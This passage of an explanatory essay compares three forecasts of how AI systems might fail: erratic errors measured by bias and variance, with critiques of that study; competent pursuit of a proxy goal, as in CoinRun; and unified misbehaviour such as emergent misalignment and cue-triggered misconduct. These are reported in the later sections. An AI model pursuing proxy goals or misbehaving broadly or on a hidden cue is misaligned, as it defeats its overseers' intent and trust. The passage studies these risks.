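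| Forecast | Many attempts at one unfamiliar task | Across unfamiliar situations |
|---|---|---|
| Incoherent failure | Different mistakes | No common aim |
| Competent pursuit of a proxy | The same wrong outcome | The same wrong aim wherever it departs from the intended one |
| A more unified agent | Similar conduct | The same traits, good or bad, in many subjects |

#### Incoherent failure

An agent built from heuristics could fail incoherently if different heuristics prevailed from one attempt to the next. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how inconsistent models' errors are, using the formula

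error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the average answer and the right one, and variance measures how much the answers scatter. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 14 has a squared bias of 16 and no variance, while one that alternates between 6 and 14 has no bias and a variance of 16. Both have an average squared error of 16. Hägele and colleagues define incoherence as the variance's share of the error, which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

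The experiments covered Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science questions, programming tasks and safety questions, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. Errors were more incoherent when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This held even among attempts at the same question, where the longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions but tended to be less coherent on the hardest, although that trend was noisy.

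The results support a forecast of erratic failures on long, difficult tasks. They are weaker evidence about whether an agent has a dangerous goal. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critical forum post, points out that a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as highly incoherent, although it almost never goes wrong. A second post, *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, argues that the experiments don't settle the conclusion. The study used models from 2025 and did not test whether competing heuristics caused the variation. Averaging several answers reduced the variance, but an agent often can't undo an action and try again.

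#### Competent pursuit of a proxy

The evidence for this forecast comes mainly from small reinforcement learning agents, such as those that ran past the coin in CoinRun. The stable preferences that Brown and Young measured also fit the forecast. Proxies can survive ordinary training because the situations that expose them may be too rare to affect it much, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues showed.

Hägele and colleagues believe the objectives in their tasks were well specified. They expect bias to dominate the errors of a capable model trained on a badly specified objective, because such a model gets better at pursuing what it was trained on. CoinRun shows that consistent errors can also arise when the reward is correct. But these agents had simple tasks with one or two obvious proxies, and a language model trained on thousands of tasks may not settle on a single proxy.

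#### A more unified agent

Emergent misalignment is the best evidence that a model's behaviour becomes more unified as its capability grows. Betley and colleagues report that it was nearly absent in weaker recent models, occurred about 20% of the time in GPT-4o, and rose to about 50% in the newer GPT-4.1. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that a language model first learns to simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. If so, we should expect unified behaviour, because users are dealing with something like a character in a story, whose traits should show up in many subjects.

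How emergent misalignment changes with capability is uncertain, because other training data have produced it strongly in much smaller models, such as Haseeb and Tahir's copies, which had only about 3 billion weights. A model can also misbehave broadly without having a unified goal. Betley and colleagues describe the misconduct as diffuse and not directed at any goal, and the models that misbehave only after a cue seem to have different characters for different contexts.

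In its summary of the *persona selection model*, Anthropic is confident that the account captures an important part of how current assistants behave, but less confident that it is complete or will remain accurate. Later training might give a model goals that do not belong to any character it simulates. Persona features would then predict the model's behaviour poorly, because such goals could guide its actions without activating those features.
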